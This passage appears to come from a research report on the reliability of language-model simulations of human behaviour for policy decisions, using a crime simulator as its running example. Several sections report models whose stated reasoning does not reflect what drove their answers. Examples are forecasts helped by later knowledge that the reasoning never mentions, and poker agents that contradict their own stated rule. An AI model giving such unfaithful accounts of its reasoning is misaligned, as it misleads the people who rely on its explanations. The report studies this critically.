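Telling a model about an experiment can also change its behaviour in unwanted ways. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, repeated the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented the task as routine, but followed it 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. Two Llama models hardly conformed either way. For reasons like this, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) requires that simulated people be unaware of the experiment, and includes a test of whether the model can guess which experiment it is in.

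CrimeMind's design can satisfy both sides because its language model plays a criminologist. The prompt can include a sentence telling the criminologist that a lottery decided where the officers went and that the offender doesn't know this. The same sentence should appear in both runs. It shouldn't mention a hotspot policing trial, because the model's training data probably includes the results of such trials.

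Dafoe and colleagues had some success with a similar approach in human surveys. Asking people to think about the situation in the abstract didn't help. Describing background facts corrected people's beliefs about those facts and closely related ones, but not about others. Building a random or haphazard event into the story tended to help with all of these beliefs, although it raised other issues.

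### How the simulated person changes

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of this problem, focusing on user drift, in which the intervention changes who the model is simulating. For example, a model that treats twelve officers as a sign of a dangerous street may also simulate a more hardened robber.

Their notation has four symbols:

- A is the intervention, here four officers or twelve.
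- L is what the prompt states about the person, such as age and sex.
- X is the person's full set of traits, including the ones the prompt leaves out.
- Y is the outcome, here whether there is a robbery.

In a real randomised trial, the average outcome under condition a is

Σ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] × P(X = x | L)

The first factor is the average outcome for people with traits x under that condition. The second is the share of people with those traits among everyone who fits the description L. It doesn't depend on A, because people have their traits before the trial begins. The simulation instead produces

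Σ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] × P(X = x | A = a, L)

The model fills in details missing from a person's description only after processing both the description and the text about the officers, so the mix of simulated people depends on the intervention.

In an invented example, the offender is either a hardened robber or an opportunist, and the prompt doesn't specify which. These are the chances of a robbery:

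| | Hardened robber | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| Four officers | 40% | 20% |
| Twelve officers | 30% | 10% |

The extra officers reduce the chance of a robbery by ten percentage points for both types of offender. If half the offenders are hardened in each run, 100 encounters lead to 30 robberies with four officers and 20 with twelve.

Now suppose the model assumes a hardened robber in 30 of the 100 encounters when the prompt contains "four officers" and in 70 when it contains "twelve". With four officers, there are 12 robberies by hardened robbers and 14 by opportunists, or 26 in total. With twelve, there are 21 and 3, or 24 in total. The extra officers appear to prevent two robberies instead of ten. If the share of hardened robbers went from 20% to 80%, the totals would be 24 and 26, and the extra officers would seem to increase robberies.

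Lin and colleagues write the relationship as

true effect = observed effect − selection bias

The selection bias is the part of the difference caused only by simulating different people. In the first version of the example, replacing 40 opportunists with hardened robbers adds eight robberies whether there are four officers or twelve, so the true effect is −2 − 8 = −10. Pairing the runs' random seeds can't remove this bias, because the same drift occurs in every pair.

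### Asking about things that can't have changed

Researchers can't observe X directly, so Lin and colleagues look for signs of drift using *negative control outcomes*, traits the intervention can't affect. For example, reading an argument about immigration can't change a person's race, so if the simulated person's race depends on which argument came first, the model is simulating different people.

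Their first experiment used questions from American opinion surveys. Each prompt gave a real respondent's age and sex, followed by a statement in favour of either stricter border security or less emphasis on enforcement. The researchers then asked how important it was to reduce illegal immigration, which was the outcome, and asked about the negative controls: race, citizenship, party, political ideology and views on five other issues. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer could not influence the next.

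They compared the answers after the two statements using the *total variation distance*:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(Z = z | A = 1, L) − P(Z = z | A = 0, L)|

Here Z is the answer to a negative control question, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose a simulated woman of 45 calls herself a Republican in 18 of 30 trials after one statement and in 9 of 30 after the other. In the remaining trials she calls herself a Democrat. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4 after the first statement and 0.3 and 0.7 after the second, so the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means the two sets of answers have none in common.

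Even without any drift, chance would keep the average distance above zero. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, the distance would average about 0.10 with 30 trials after each statement and about 0.25 with five.

Lin and colleagues tested six models: two versions of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B, the much smaller Gemma-3-4B, and Gemini 3 Flash. They simulated 100 people with 30 trials each, but cost limited the Gemini runs to ten people with five trials each. In two further experiments, a simulated user discussed a book or a film with a chatbot told to describe it favourably or unfavourably.

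Lin and colleagues found substantial drift across models and in all three experiments, though the amount varied considerably. In the film experiment, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B drifted very little. They suggest that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring what the prompt leaves out. This explanation doesn't fit the survey experiment, where the small Gemma-3-4B drifted most.

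Some of the negative controls are also debatable. A real person who has just read an argument for border security might describe their politics a little differently, so a change in stated ideology isn't always drift. Race and citizenship are safer controls because reading an argument shouldn't change them.

### Adding traits until the drift stops

Lin and colleagues tried to reduce drift by giving the simulated person more traits, two at a time. They asked for each trait after both versions of the intervention, pooled the answers, picked one at random and put it in the prompt for both versions. Then they repeated the experiment and measured the distance again.

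In the survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status first made drift worse in several models, including Gemma-3 and Qwen3. Adding religion and religious attendance then reduced drift in many models. Drift fell further before levelling off as questions chosen for their relevance to the topic were added, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants. In the book and film experiments, many models improved, but GPT-OSS-20B changed little.

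Researchers usually give personas generic traits, so a longer demographic profile may not make a simulated experiment any safer. CrimeMind's offenders have a gender, a race and a home, but the model can't learn from these how hardened they are, and their criminal record is more relevant to that.

The estimated effects changed during the early rounds and then settled. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that drift had distorted the first estimates, which is reasonable. But they didn't run the same experiments on people, so the later estimates could be stable and still wrong. Gui and Toubia did compare their simulation with people, and its error rose after the fifteenth trait. Adding traits may make the two versions of a simulation more comparable with each other while making both less realistic.

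How the prompt states a trait also matters. Ren and colleagues changed a simulated person's attitude to risk and checked whether unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case, changed too. When the prompt gave a definite colour preference, the choice shifted noticeably in at most 3.6% of 477 test cases. When it stated that the person had no preference, the choice shifted in 38% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. So "Station Road had twelve robberies last month" will probably work better than "the number of officers tells you nothing about the street". But in some models, stating a preference for muted colours also weakened an effect of the person's attitude to risk that the researchers wanted to keep.

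### Chicago in August 2020

CrimeMind's protest experiment changed far more than one fact. Zeng and colleagues added a description of the August 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, including heightened social tension, to the prompts for simulated offenders in Chicago. They then compared the simulated crime map with the city's records for that month.

| Measure | Without the protests | With the protests |
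|---|---|---|
| Share of real hotspots found (HR@1.0) | 0.4257 | 0.4478 |
| Divergence from the real map (lower is better) | 0.0776 | 0.0672 |
| Match with hotspots that were new during the protests | 0.4902 | 0.5490 |

All three measures improved a little. The last pair of figures would fit 25 and 28 hotspots out of 51, a gain of three. Each condition has only one result, so chance could explain some or all of the improvement.

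If the improvement is real, the model may have inferred how tension and crowds would affect an offender in each area, as Zeng and colleagues believe, or it may have recalled what happened. CrimeMind's default language model came out in 2024, so its training data could include four years of writing about that summer. It is unlikely to have memorised crime figures for individual block groups, but news reports about which parts of Chicago had unrest might have been enough to improve its predictions. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes the same problem in finance. Training data often includes both a company's announcement and later articles about how its share price reacted, so a model may recall the reaction rather than predict it.

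Telling the model to forget doesn't solve this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models forecasting questions from 2023 to 2025. The models did much better on events from before their training ended than on later ones. Telling them to use only what was known before January 2023 closed 48% of that gap, and 33% for politics and world affairs. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned anything from after that date, even when their forecasts benefited from it. A simulated offender's explanation that mentions only crowds and tension is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't remember the real events.

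Changing the prompt would be more informative. In Bose's experiments, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 46% of trials when the prompt named Asch's experiment, used his lines and gave the model an agreeable personality. With invented symbols in place of the lines, the figure was 4%, which suggests that the model had recognised the original. For gpt-oss-120B, it fell only from 97% to 86%. A similar test of the protest scenario could use three new prompts:

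| Change to the prompt | If the model reasons from the conditions | If the model remembers 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Give the date but don't mention protests | Little improvement | The map improves |
| Describe the same conditions in an unnamed city, with no date | The map improves | Little improvement |
| Keep the date and city but move the protests to other neighbourhoods | New hotspots follow the description | New hotspots stay where they were in 2020 |

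The first test is the weakest because the model could also infer the pandemic from the date and reason from that. The third is the most useful for policy. A city preparing for a protest needs to know what would happen along next month's route, and a model's memory of the 2020 routes won't help with that.

### Negative controls for a patrol test

To check whether changing the number of officers also changes what the model assumes about other facts, a researcher could ask it control questions about the same encounter, with four officers in the prompt and then with twelve. According to Dafoe and colleagues, a good control question is about something that people might infer from the changed detail, that would affect the outcome, and that the real intervention couldn't alter.

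| Question | How useful is it? |
|---|---|
| How many robberies did this street have last year? | Good. Today's patrols can't change the past, and a model that assumes danger should give a higher number. |
| How old was the offender when first arrested? | Good. A younger age would suggest that the model has switched to a more hardened offender. |
| How tall are the buildings? | Poor. Patrols can't change the answer, but neither would an assumption of danger. |
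| What is the area's average income? | Poor. CrimeMind's prompt already includes it. |
| How dangerous does the street feel tonight? | Poor. The sight of an officer can change how safe a real street feels. |

The researcher should also compare two batches of answers from the four-officer prompt to measure the distance that arises by chance. If the distance between the four-officer and twelve-officer answers is clearly larger, the prompt needs more background. Lin and colleagues had to invent the missing traits, but a city has records of last year's robberies and can put the real number in both prompts. The researcher should then repeat the test with a different control question, because the model can now copy the answer to the first one from the prompt.

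Even if a model answers questions about a person consistently, its decisions may still not match those answers. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, models often reported correctly that a person had no colour preference, but the person's attitude to risk then affected the choice of colour. So the researcher should also test a decision, such as whether the same offender robbed a lone stranger a year ago on another street with no officers nearby. Today's patrol on Station Road can't have affected that decision, so if the model is more likely to answer yes when the prompt mentions twelve officers, the prompt has changed the simulated offender as well as the patrol.

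## Does a realistic simulation predict policy effects correctly?

Researchers often defend a simulated policy effect by showing that the simulation matches current conditions. They argue that if the agents behave like real people today, they should also react like real people to a new policy. CrimeMind's accuracy at finding hotspots is evidence of this *statistical realism*, meaning how closely simulated responses match observed human responses under existing conditions.

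The argument can fail even in a very simple case.

| | Four officers (today) | Six officers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Station Road | 12 robberies | 11 robberies | −1 |
| Simulated Station Road | 12 robberies | 6 robberies | −6 |

The simulation matches today's count exactly, but its effect is six times too large. This can happen without any user drift, if the same simulated offender reacts too strongly to police. An unrealistic simulation can also get the effect right. A simulation with 20 robberies under four officers and 19 under six would look unrealistic, but an error that is the same in both runs disappears when the researcher subtracts one count from the other.

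The economist Robert Lucas made a similar objection to economic models in 1976. Governments were predicting the effects of new policies with equations fitted to data from old ones. But people change their behaviour when policy changes, so the equations may not hold under the new policy. A common example is Fort Knox, where the US government stores gold. Nobody has ever robbed it, however many guards were on duty, so a model fitted to its records would wrongly predict that removing the guards would not increase the risk of robbery.

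Lucas wanted economists to model people's aims and the limits on their choices, and to work out from these how people would respond to a new policy. A language-model agent looks like a step in that direction because it makes a new decision in each situation, but it learned how people respond to police from text. Comparing the simulation with last month's crime map can't show whether the agent learned this correctly, because the map reflects only the patrols in place that month.

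### Realistic answers, wrong effects

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) measured realism and effect accuracy on the same simulated people. Li and Ji started from an experiment that randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to a control group or to one of 11 interventions about climate change. The interventions included reading about the scientific consensus and writing a letter to future generations. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action (a task that could get up to eight trees planted). Li and Ji put all three measures on a scale from 0 to 100.

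Li and Ji then gave three language models each participant's profile, including age, education, politics and household appliances, and the text of any intervention the participant had received. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which were small and cheap when they came out and are now old. For comparison, they also fitted two kinds of regression, a standard statistical method, to the same information.

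| | Average error in a person's answers | Average error in the treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |
| Ratio | 1.07 | 2.10 |

The language models were almost as realistic as the regressions but had about twice their error on treatment effects.

But the regressions had a large advantage, because Li and Ji fitted a separate one to each group, including people who had already received the intervention. Nobody can do that for a policy that hasn't been tried, so the 2.10 isn't evidence that a city should use regression to forecast a new policy. The comparison still shows that two methods can be about equally realistic and differ greatly on effects.

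Part of every error in the last column also comes from the human data. Li and Ji compared effects country by country, which leaves an average of about 80 people per intervention in each country. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, even a perfect forecast of the true effect would differ from the measured effect by about three points.

Choosing a prompt for its realism can make a simulation worse at predicting policy effects. Li and Ji used the control group to choose the most realistic prompt, as a researcher would have to before a policy exists. The chosen prompt included the real answers of six similar people. It gave all three models their lowest error on individual answers, but it increased the error on treatment effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of tree planting, this error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.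 Another prompt had the model reason from the person's values to their beliefs and sense of duty. It reduced the treatment-effect error in eight of the nine combinations, but its realism was mixed, so a team that selected for realism would not have chosen it.

Realism also didn't help identify the countries where the predicted effects were reliable. The correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, three of the ten countries with the most realistic answers were also among the ten with the most accurate effects, when chance alone would produce one or two. Two further climate experiments, with 20,785 participants, also showed no consistent relationship.

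One cause seems to be that the models tie behaviour too closely to attitudes. Among the real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of just 0.11 with tree planting. The correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. When Li and Ji rewrote an intervention to argue the opposite case, the predicted effects on belief and policy support generally changed in the right direction, but those on tree planting followed no clear pattern. Telling the model that behaviour changes less than attitudes didn't reliably fix this.

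In a robbery simulation, a model may correctly infer that an extra officer makes an offender more worried about arrest, but then assume too readily that a worried offender goes home. Li and Ji studied only climate change, so the size of this problem in crime simulations is unknown.

### Do newer models do better?

Newer models still get the size of effects wrong, and not always in the same direction. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) compared frontier models with Chiron, a language model they had trained on human data, including the published results of 63 experiments. They measured 25 effects from studies outside the training data using *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. A d of 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The frontier models' average errors relative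 to the human results ranged from 1.25 to 3.90, while Chiron's was 0.22.

Those errors are partly due to simulated people giving answers that are too much alike. The effect size d is the change in the average answer divided by the standard deviation, so a spread that is too small makes d too large. Suppose an intervention raises the average answer on a seven-point scale by 0.5. If the real answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, d is 0.33. If the simulated ones have a standard deviation of 0.25, d is 2, although the average moved by the same amount. A simulated fall from twelve robberies to nine doesn't have this problem, because it isn't divided by the spread of the answers. The result also shows that realism can help. Chiron was trained to reproduce the spread of human answers as well as the effects, and a more realistic spread makes d more accurate.

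*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5, a current model, underestimated how much an intervention changed Americans' beliefs about social norms. Simulated Americans were told that 79% of Americans think people in the US should try to fight global warming. This changed their beliefs by 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for real people. Sonnet did not reproduce the human result even though it identified the original experiment every time the researchers checked.

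Sonnet did better on what people intended to do. It passed three of four tests of whether its effect was close enough to the human one. But Shao and colleagues point out that a forecast of no effect at all would have passed all four. Such a forecast passes whenever

|b| + 1.645 × SE < δ

Here b is the effect in the human study, SE is its standard error (a measure of how much chance may have shifted it), and δ is the largest error the researcher will accept. Suppose a patrol trial finds one fewer robbery per street, with a standard error of 0.5, and the city accepts errors of up to two. The left side is 1 + 0.82 = 1.82, which is below 2, so a simulation whose offenders ignored the police could pass as accurate.

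The same check gives a fairer picture of some well-known favourable results. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, and its predictions correlated at 0.81 with the real effects. Shao and colleagues looked at 156 of these effects and found that GPT-4 came acceptably close on 58. A forecast of zero would also have passed on 42 of the 58. On the other 16, GPT-4 succeeded where zero failed, which a model with no knowledge of the effects would be expected to do only once or twice. GPT-4's predictions therefore contained real information about the effects, but the count of 58 successes greatly overstates how much.

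Most of these studies measured answers to questions. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) used official vaccination records from two field experiments that tried to increase COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. They trained four open-weight models on a fifth of each trial and had them predict the rest. The trained models matched the vaccination rates in most groups to within sampling error. In Sweden, however, their typical error on the treatment effects was 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for a forecast of no effect. In Ghana, their errors ranged from 6.1 to 13.3 points, compared with 10.2 for a forecast of no effect.

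The predictions for a cash payment in Sweden show what went wrong. Among the fifth of participants used for training, the payment raised vaccination by 1.6 percentage points. The trained models predicted an increase of 1.6 to 2.8 points, but the increase among the remaining participants was 4.7. The models had learned the vaccination rates in the training sample, including its errors, and added little information about the payment's effect. GPT-4o came closer without this training, predicting 4.2 points. However, the published study reported the same figure before GPT-4o's training ended, so the model may have learned it from there.

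### Personas in a game and banners in a shop

A realism check can be easy to pass because it requires much less data than estimating an effect does. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (Nakajima, 2026), GPT-4.1 played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as sixteen personas. The panel met the realism criterion, a cooperation rate between 36% and 63%, in three of four versions of the game and missed it by about one percentage point in the fourth.

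Nakajima then tested the effect of raising the chance of another round from 10% to 90%, which gives players more reason to cooperate. Cooperation rose by about eight percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 33. Although the panel had passed most of its realism checks, there were too few games (six per persona in each version) to tell whether it responded to the change at all. This doesn't show that the effect was wrong. A more troubling result came from a separate experiment, in which GPT-4.1 without a persona went from cooperating in none of 40 cases to cooperating in 37 when one instruction was reworded and moved.

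Online shops run A/B tests all the time, so they have many real treatment effects to compare with simulated ones. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 past tests of marketing material such as banners. Each simulation used 1,000 agents, each with the profile of a real customer who had taken part in the test. The agents saw both versions, and the researchers compared how often they clicked on each.

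The simulation got the direction of the effect right in about 70% of tests. Always guessing that the new version was better would have been right in 57%. The real effects were so small and noisy that Hut and Masoero estimate a repeat of the same test on real customers would agree with the original only 69% of the time. Because 57% and 69% are so close, these tests can hardly distinguish a good simulation from that constant guess. The agents also tended to favour the new version, which would produce some agreement with the real results even if their responses did not depend on the particular banners.

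The simulation failed more clearly at predicting the size of the effects, with an average error several times the size of a typical real effect. When the researchers sorted the results into "launch", "don't launch" and "undecided", the simulation agreed with the real test 41% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Hut and Masoero reduced the size errors by simulating an earlier period, when both groups saw the old version, and measuring how much more the agents clicked than real customers did. Applying this correction to 16 of the tests cut the squared error about 77-fold. However, most of the real effects were tiny, so anything that shrinks the simulated effects towards zero will greatly reduce the error. The correction would be more convincing if it beat a forecast of zero on the same tests. It also requires records of what each person did before the change, such as a shop's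 customer records, and a city has no such records for its robbers.

### More news in the feed

A simulation of social media produced more encouraging results. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave 13,835 agents feeds of 40 real posts from Twitter/X and let them like, comment, repost or follow. For some agents, the program replaced two or four posts with news from reliable outlets. Engagement with news rose, as it had in a 2024 experiment by Yu and colleagues that got YouTube to recommend more news to real users.

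The two studies added different amounts of news, so Li and colleagues divided each effect by its "dose", the increase in news as a share of what people saw.

| | Increase in share of news shown | Increase in share of news chosen | Effect divided by dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two posts added | 4.93 points | 6.55 points | 1.33 |
| Simulation, four posts added | 9.86 points | 10.98 points | 1.11 |
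| YouTube experiment | 11.99 points | 16.29 points | 1.36 |

The simulation and the experiment agree in direction, and their ratios are of similar size. But agents who clicked at random would score about 1, because news would make up the same share of their clicks as of their feeds. Only the part above 1 suggests a particular interest in the added news. The version with four added posts came closest to the dose in the YouTube experiment. Its agents exceeded random clicking by 0.11, compared with 0.36 for the real users. On this reading, the simulation captured less than a third of the human response beyond chance.

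The human ratio is also uncertain because it depends on how the dose is calculated. Yu and colleagues reported a dose of 8.73 points, and Li and colleagues recalculated it from the data to match how they measured the effect. Their choice is reasonable, but the original figure would give a ratio of 1.87. The human study also measured what people watched on YouTube over two weeks, while the simulation measured likes, comments, reposts and follows over 20 steps.

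More importantly, the comparison doesn't cover the simulation's most striking finding. Moving two news posts to the top of the feed produced about seven times as much engagement with news as leaving them in random places. In the control group, 70% of the agents' actions went to the first three posts. Real users also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll, whereas the model receives all 40 posts as one long text and may favour whatever comes first. Li and colleagues advise caution about the size of this effect and found no comparable human study, so a platform choosing between the two policies would be relying on a result that hasn't been checked against real users.

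The direction of an effect may be easier to predict than its size in other settings too. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated groups discussing foreign-policy decisions, such as whether a rival state had caused a military incident on purpose. The effects had the same direction as in human groups in five of six comparisons. This supports using simulations to decide which experiments to run, the only use Zhu and colleagues propose. However, the human study dates from 2022, so GPT-4o may have had some knowledge of its results.

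### Forty policies with known results

Researchers can also ask a language model directly what effect a policy would have, without simulating anybody. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) collected 40 published findings, some of them surprising. In one, Israeli daycare centres began fining parents who picked up their children late, and more parents came late. Four models answered questions about all 40 cases, with five prompt styles and ten repetitions of each.

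The models were right 79.6% of the time overall, but only 39% of the time about the daycare fines and 38% of the time about American laws that let people carry concealed guns, which He counts as having increased violent crime. According to He, language models tend to fail when a finding contradicts intuition, a "fundamental limitation" of current models.

The individual models' scores don't support such a strong claim. The direction questions asked whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same without the policy.

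| Model | Questions about direction | Surprising cases among these | All 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3% | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6% | 73.5% | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 64.8% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 43.2% | 67.6% |

GPT-5.2 was no less accurate on surprising cases than on the rest, and stronger models have come out since. Across all four models, accuracy on questions about direction was 69% for surprising cases and 68.2% for obvious ones. He's argument rests instead on the finding that asking a model to reason step by step helped less on surprising cases, raising accuracy by 14 points compared with 27 on obvious ones. That difference isn't evidence of a limit that later models can't overcome.

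The wording of the questions may explain some of the errors. They ask what would have happened *without* the policy, so a model that describes what the policy did will get the direction backwards. When the right answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers to these questions were "decrease". Misreading would also explain why the models did so poorly on obvious cases. The remaining 14 questions had yes-or-no answers, and the right answer to every one was "no". The models scored 98.7% on these, but a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%.

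GPT-5.2's high score may partly reflect memory of the studies. All 40 were published by 2020 and were deliberately chosen to be prominent enough to appear in the models' training data. The models did no better on studies with more citations, which has been taken as evidence against simple recall. But if a model has read about all 40 studies, the number of citations may make little difference. The benchmark doesn't test whether GPT-5.2 can predict the effect of a policy that nobody has tried yet.

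### Predicting results that nobody has seen

Results that appeared after a model's training ended are a better test. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models economists' registered plans for studies, almost all randomised trials, and asked for numerical forecasts. The models had no internet access. For GPT-6 Astra, Vivalt used 862 results from 21 papers that first came out in May 2026 or later.

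The median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Many of the real effects were small, so the comparison with simpler forecasts is more informative. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for a forecast of zero and 0.035 for a forecast using the average effect from the other papers. For most of the models, the ranges given as 80% likely contained the result about 80% of the time. An earlier study by Luke Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative strength of effects in unpublished studies, according to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025).

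So language models can predict, with some accuracy, policy effects that weren't in their training data. But Vivalt's models forecast each effect directly from a description of the trial, without playing the participants. The results therefore don't show that a simulated population built on the same models would be as accurate. A simulation adds many possible sources of error, such as the movement rule and the wording of each agent's prompt.

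Testing a simulation properly requires what *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) calls a direct forecast evaluation, in which an experimenter chooses an action, real people respond to it, and somebody scores the model's forecast against their response. Researchers should also publish the forecast before the trial begins, so that neither the model nor the person adjusting its prompts can already know the result. Vivalt instead had to rely on the models' training dates and search for earlier leaks of each result. Li and colleagues suggest forecasting first for their own news-feed simulation.

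For patrols, the researchers would find a city that is about to assign extra officers to streets by lottery. Before the trial starts, they would publish the program, the prompts, the exact version of the language model, and the predicted change in crime on the treated streets, on nearby streets and in the whole city. Each prediction needs a range as well as a single number. When the trial ends, they would compare the simulation's errors with those of three simpler forecasts: no effect, the average effect in earlier patrol trials, and the answer the same language model gives when asked directly.

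One trial wouldn't be enough to test the simulation's predictions. If the simulation predicts an 8% fall in crime and the trial finds 10%, give or take 12 percentage points, a forecast of zero also fits the result. The researchers would need a series of trials, some large enough to rule out zero and some in places where patrols may achieve little, as in Bogotá. A simulation that predicts a fall of about 10% everywhere could match most trials of hotspot policing, but a city couldn't use it to find out whether its own plan is an exception.

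## Do agents' stated reasons reflect what drove their decisions?

A simulated offender on Station Road passes a student walking alone and does nothing. The log records the agent's explanation as "Two officers are on patrol nearby, so the risk of arrest is too high." This is a *stated reason*, the explanation an agent gives in words for its decision. Before a police chief concludes from a hundred such entries that patrols deter robbers, there are three different questions to ask about each stated reason.

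| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the reason sound sensible? | The judgement of readers, preferably ones who know about crime |
| Does it name what moved the model? | Changes to the prompt, to see which of them change the decision |
| Does it match why real offenders hold back? | Evidence about real offenders |

Researchers call the first property *plausibility*. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated reason names the factors that caused the decision. *What People Almost Did* (Kim and Boggust, 2026) proposes the term "representational adequacy" for how well a stated reason matches real people's reasoning.

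A reason can have one of these properties without the others. If the model actually declined because of the area's average income, its explanation is unfaithful, even though it sounds sensible and some real robbers do avoid the police. If the number of officers did drive the model's decision, the explanation is faithful. But if the real robbers on that street are usually too drunk to notice a patrol, the chief still hasn't learned how they decide.

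Plausibility is the easiest of the three to achieve. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) points out that role-playing methods mostly aim for agents that stay in character and give sensible justifications. Meeting those aims doesn't make the agents' behaviour valid.

The reasons matter because the same behaviour can call for different policies. Kim and Boggust describe two teenagers who post nothing on social media. One deletes a draft for fear of who might see it, and the other never thinks of posting. Likewise, two men may pass the student on Station Road without robbing her, one because he noticed an officer and the other because he never considered it. Neither man appears in police records, though the patrol deterred only the first.

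We can't distinguish these cases by checking whether the crime map is accurate. Zeng and colleagues ran the Chicago simulation with eight different language models, and seven of them found between 70% and 73% of the real hotspots when the list of predictions was twice as long as needed. The seven models may have produced similar maps for quite different reasons.

### The verdict comes first

CrimeMind's language model has to reply in JSON, a format of labelled fields that a program can read. The first field, "status", is true if the offender commits a crime and false otherwise. The victim's ID follows if there is one, and the "reasoning" field comes last.

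A language model chooses each word based on the text before it. Here the verdict comes before the reasoning, so the written explanation can't have influenced the verdict. Once the model has answered "false", the natural way to continue the text is to argue for that answer.

The prompt does ask the model to think step by step, and its final instruction is to build the JSON from the "detailed step-by-step reasoning above". But it also forbids any text outside the JSON, so no reasoning comes before it. CrimeMind's default model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, doesn't produce hidden reasoning before its answer either. In their instructions for scoring street photographs, Zeng and colleagues used the opposite order, with the reasoning before the scores.

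*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses almost the same layout as the offender prompt, with an answer followed by an explanation, and calls the explanation "post-hoc", meaning after the fact. A post-hoc explanation can still be correct. The number of officers may strongly affect the model's computation before it writes "false", and the explanation may then mention that number. But a reader can't tell from the explanation whether this happened.

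CrimeMind's prompt also casts the model as a criminologist, so the explanation is an expert's account of why somebody else would hold back. It isn't presented as a description of what drove the model's own verdict. Because the prompt includes the number of officers and a question about whether the risk of getting caught is low enough, the explanations are likely to mention patrols whether or not patrols affected the verdict.

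### Reasoning before the decision

The obvious fix is to move the "reasoning" field ahead of "status", so that the written reasoning can influence the verdict, but this may also change which verdicts the agents reach. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, had three models answer survey questions about affordable housing, either directly or after writing a short explanation. The answers differed in 20.6% to 35.3% of the comparisons, though some would have differed even between identical prompts because each answer was sampled at random. Anyone who reverses the fields in CrimeMind should still check the crime map and the patrol effect again, because the simulator may behave noticeably differently.

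Asking for the explanation first also has a practical drawback. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, found that only larger models could reliably explain before answering, and that models made fewer formatting errors when they answered first. They tested models that work with images as well as text, but a small model like CrimeMind's default could have the same problems.

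Another option is a reasoning model, which writes a long working text, often hidden from the user, before its answer. In CrimeMind's format, the verdict would follow this text, but the visible explanation would still follow the verdict. The researcher would have two accounts of each decision, and they might not agree.

With either remedy, an agent's decision may still not follow from its reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested this with poker, where a program can check each step. The agents had to write down their chance of winning, the minimum chance at which matching the current bet pays off, a rule for comparing the two, and a decision. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance at 42% and the minimum at 16.7%. Its rule was to raise the bet if its chance exceeded the minimum by more than five percentage points, but it only matched the bet and explained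 that its hand had "marginal strength".

Haiku contradicted its own rule in this way in 13.9% of decisions in one run. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically and leave out qualifications, the rate fell to 6.8%. In the main test, 99.5% of such contradictions were on the cautious side. They made up a third of the Haiku errors Wang could classify, compared with 8% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model. All the models carried out the decision they had stated in more than 98% of cases. So a simulation can pass a check that agents act on their stated decisions, even though those decisions don't always follow from their reasoning.

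A similar lean towards caution in a robbery simulation would produce offenders who note an easy victim and no police, but still don't commit the robbery. Wang tested only poker, so this is only a possibility to look for.

Written reasoning can also leave out something that influenced the answer. In the forecasting experiments of *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, models benefited from knowledge of later events that their reasoning rarely mentioned.

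### Evidence for and against

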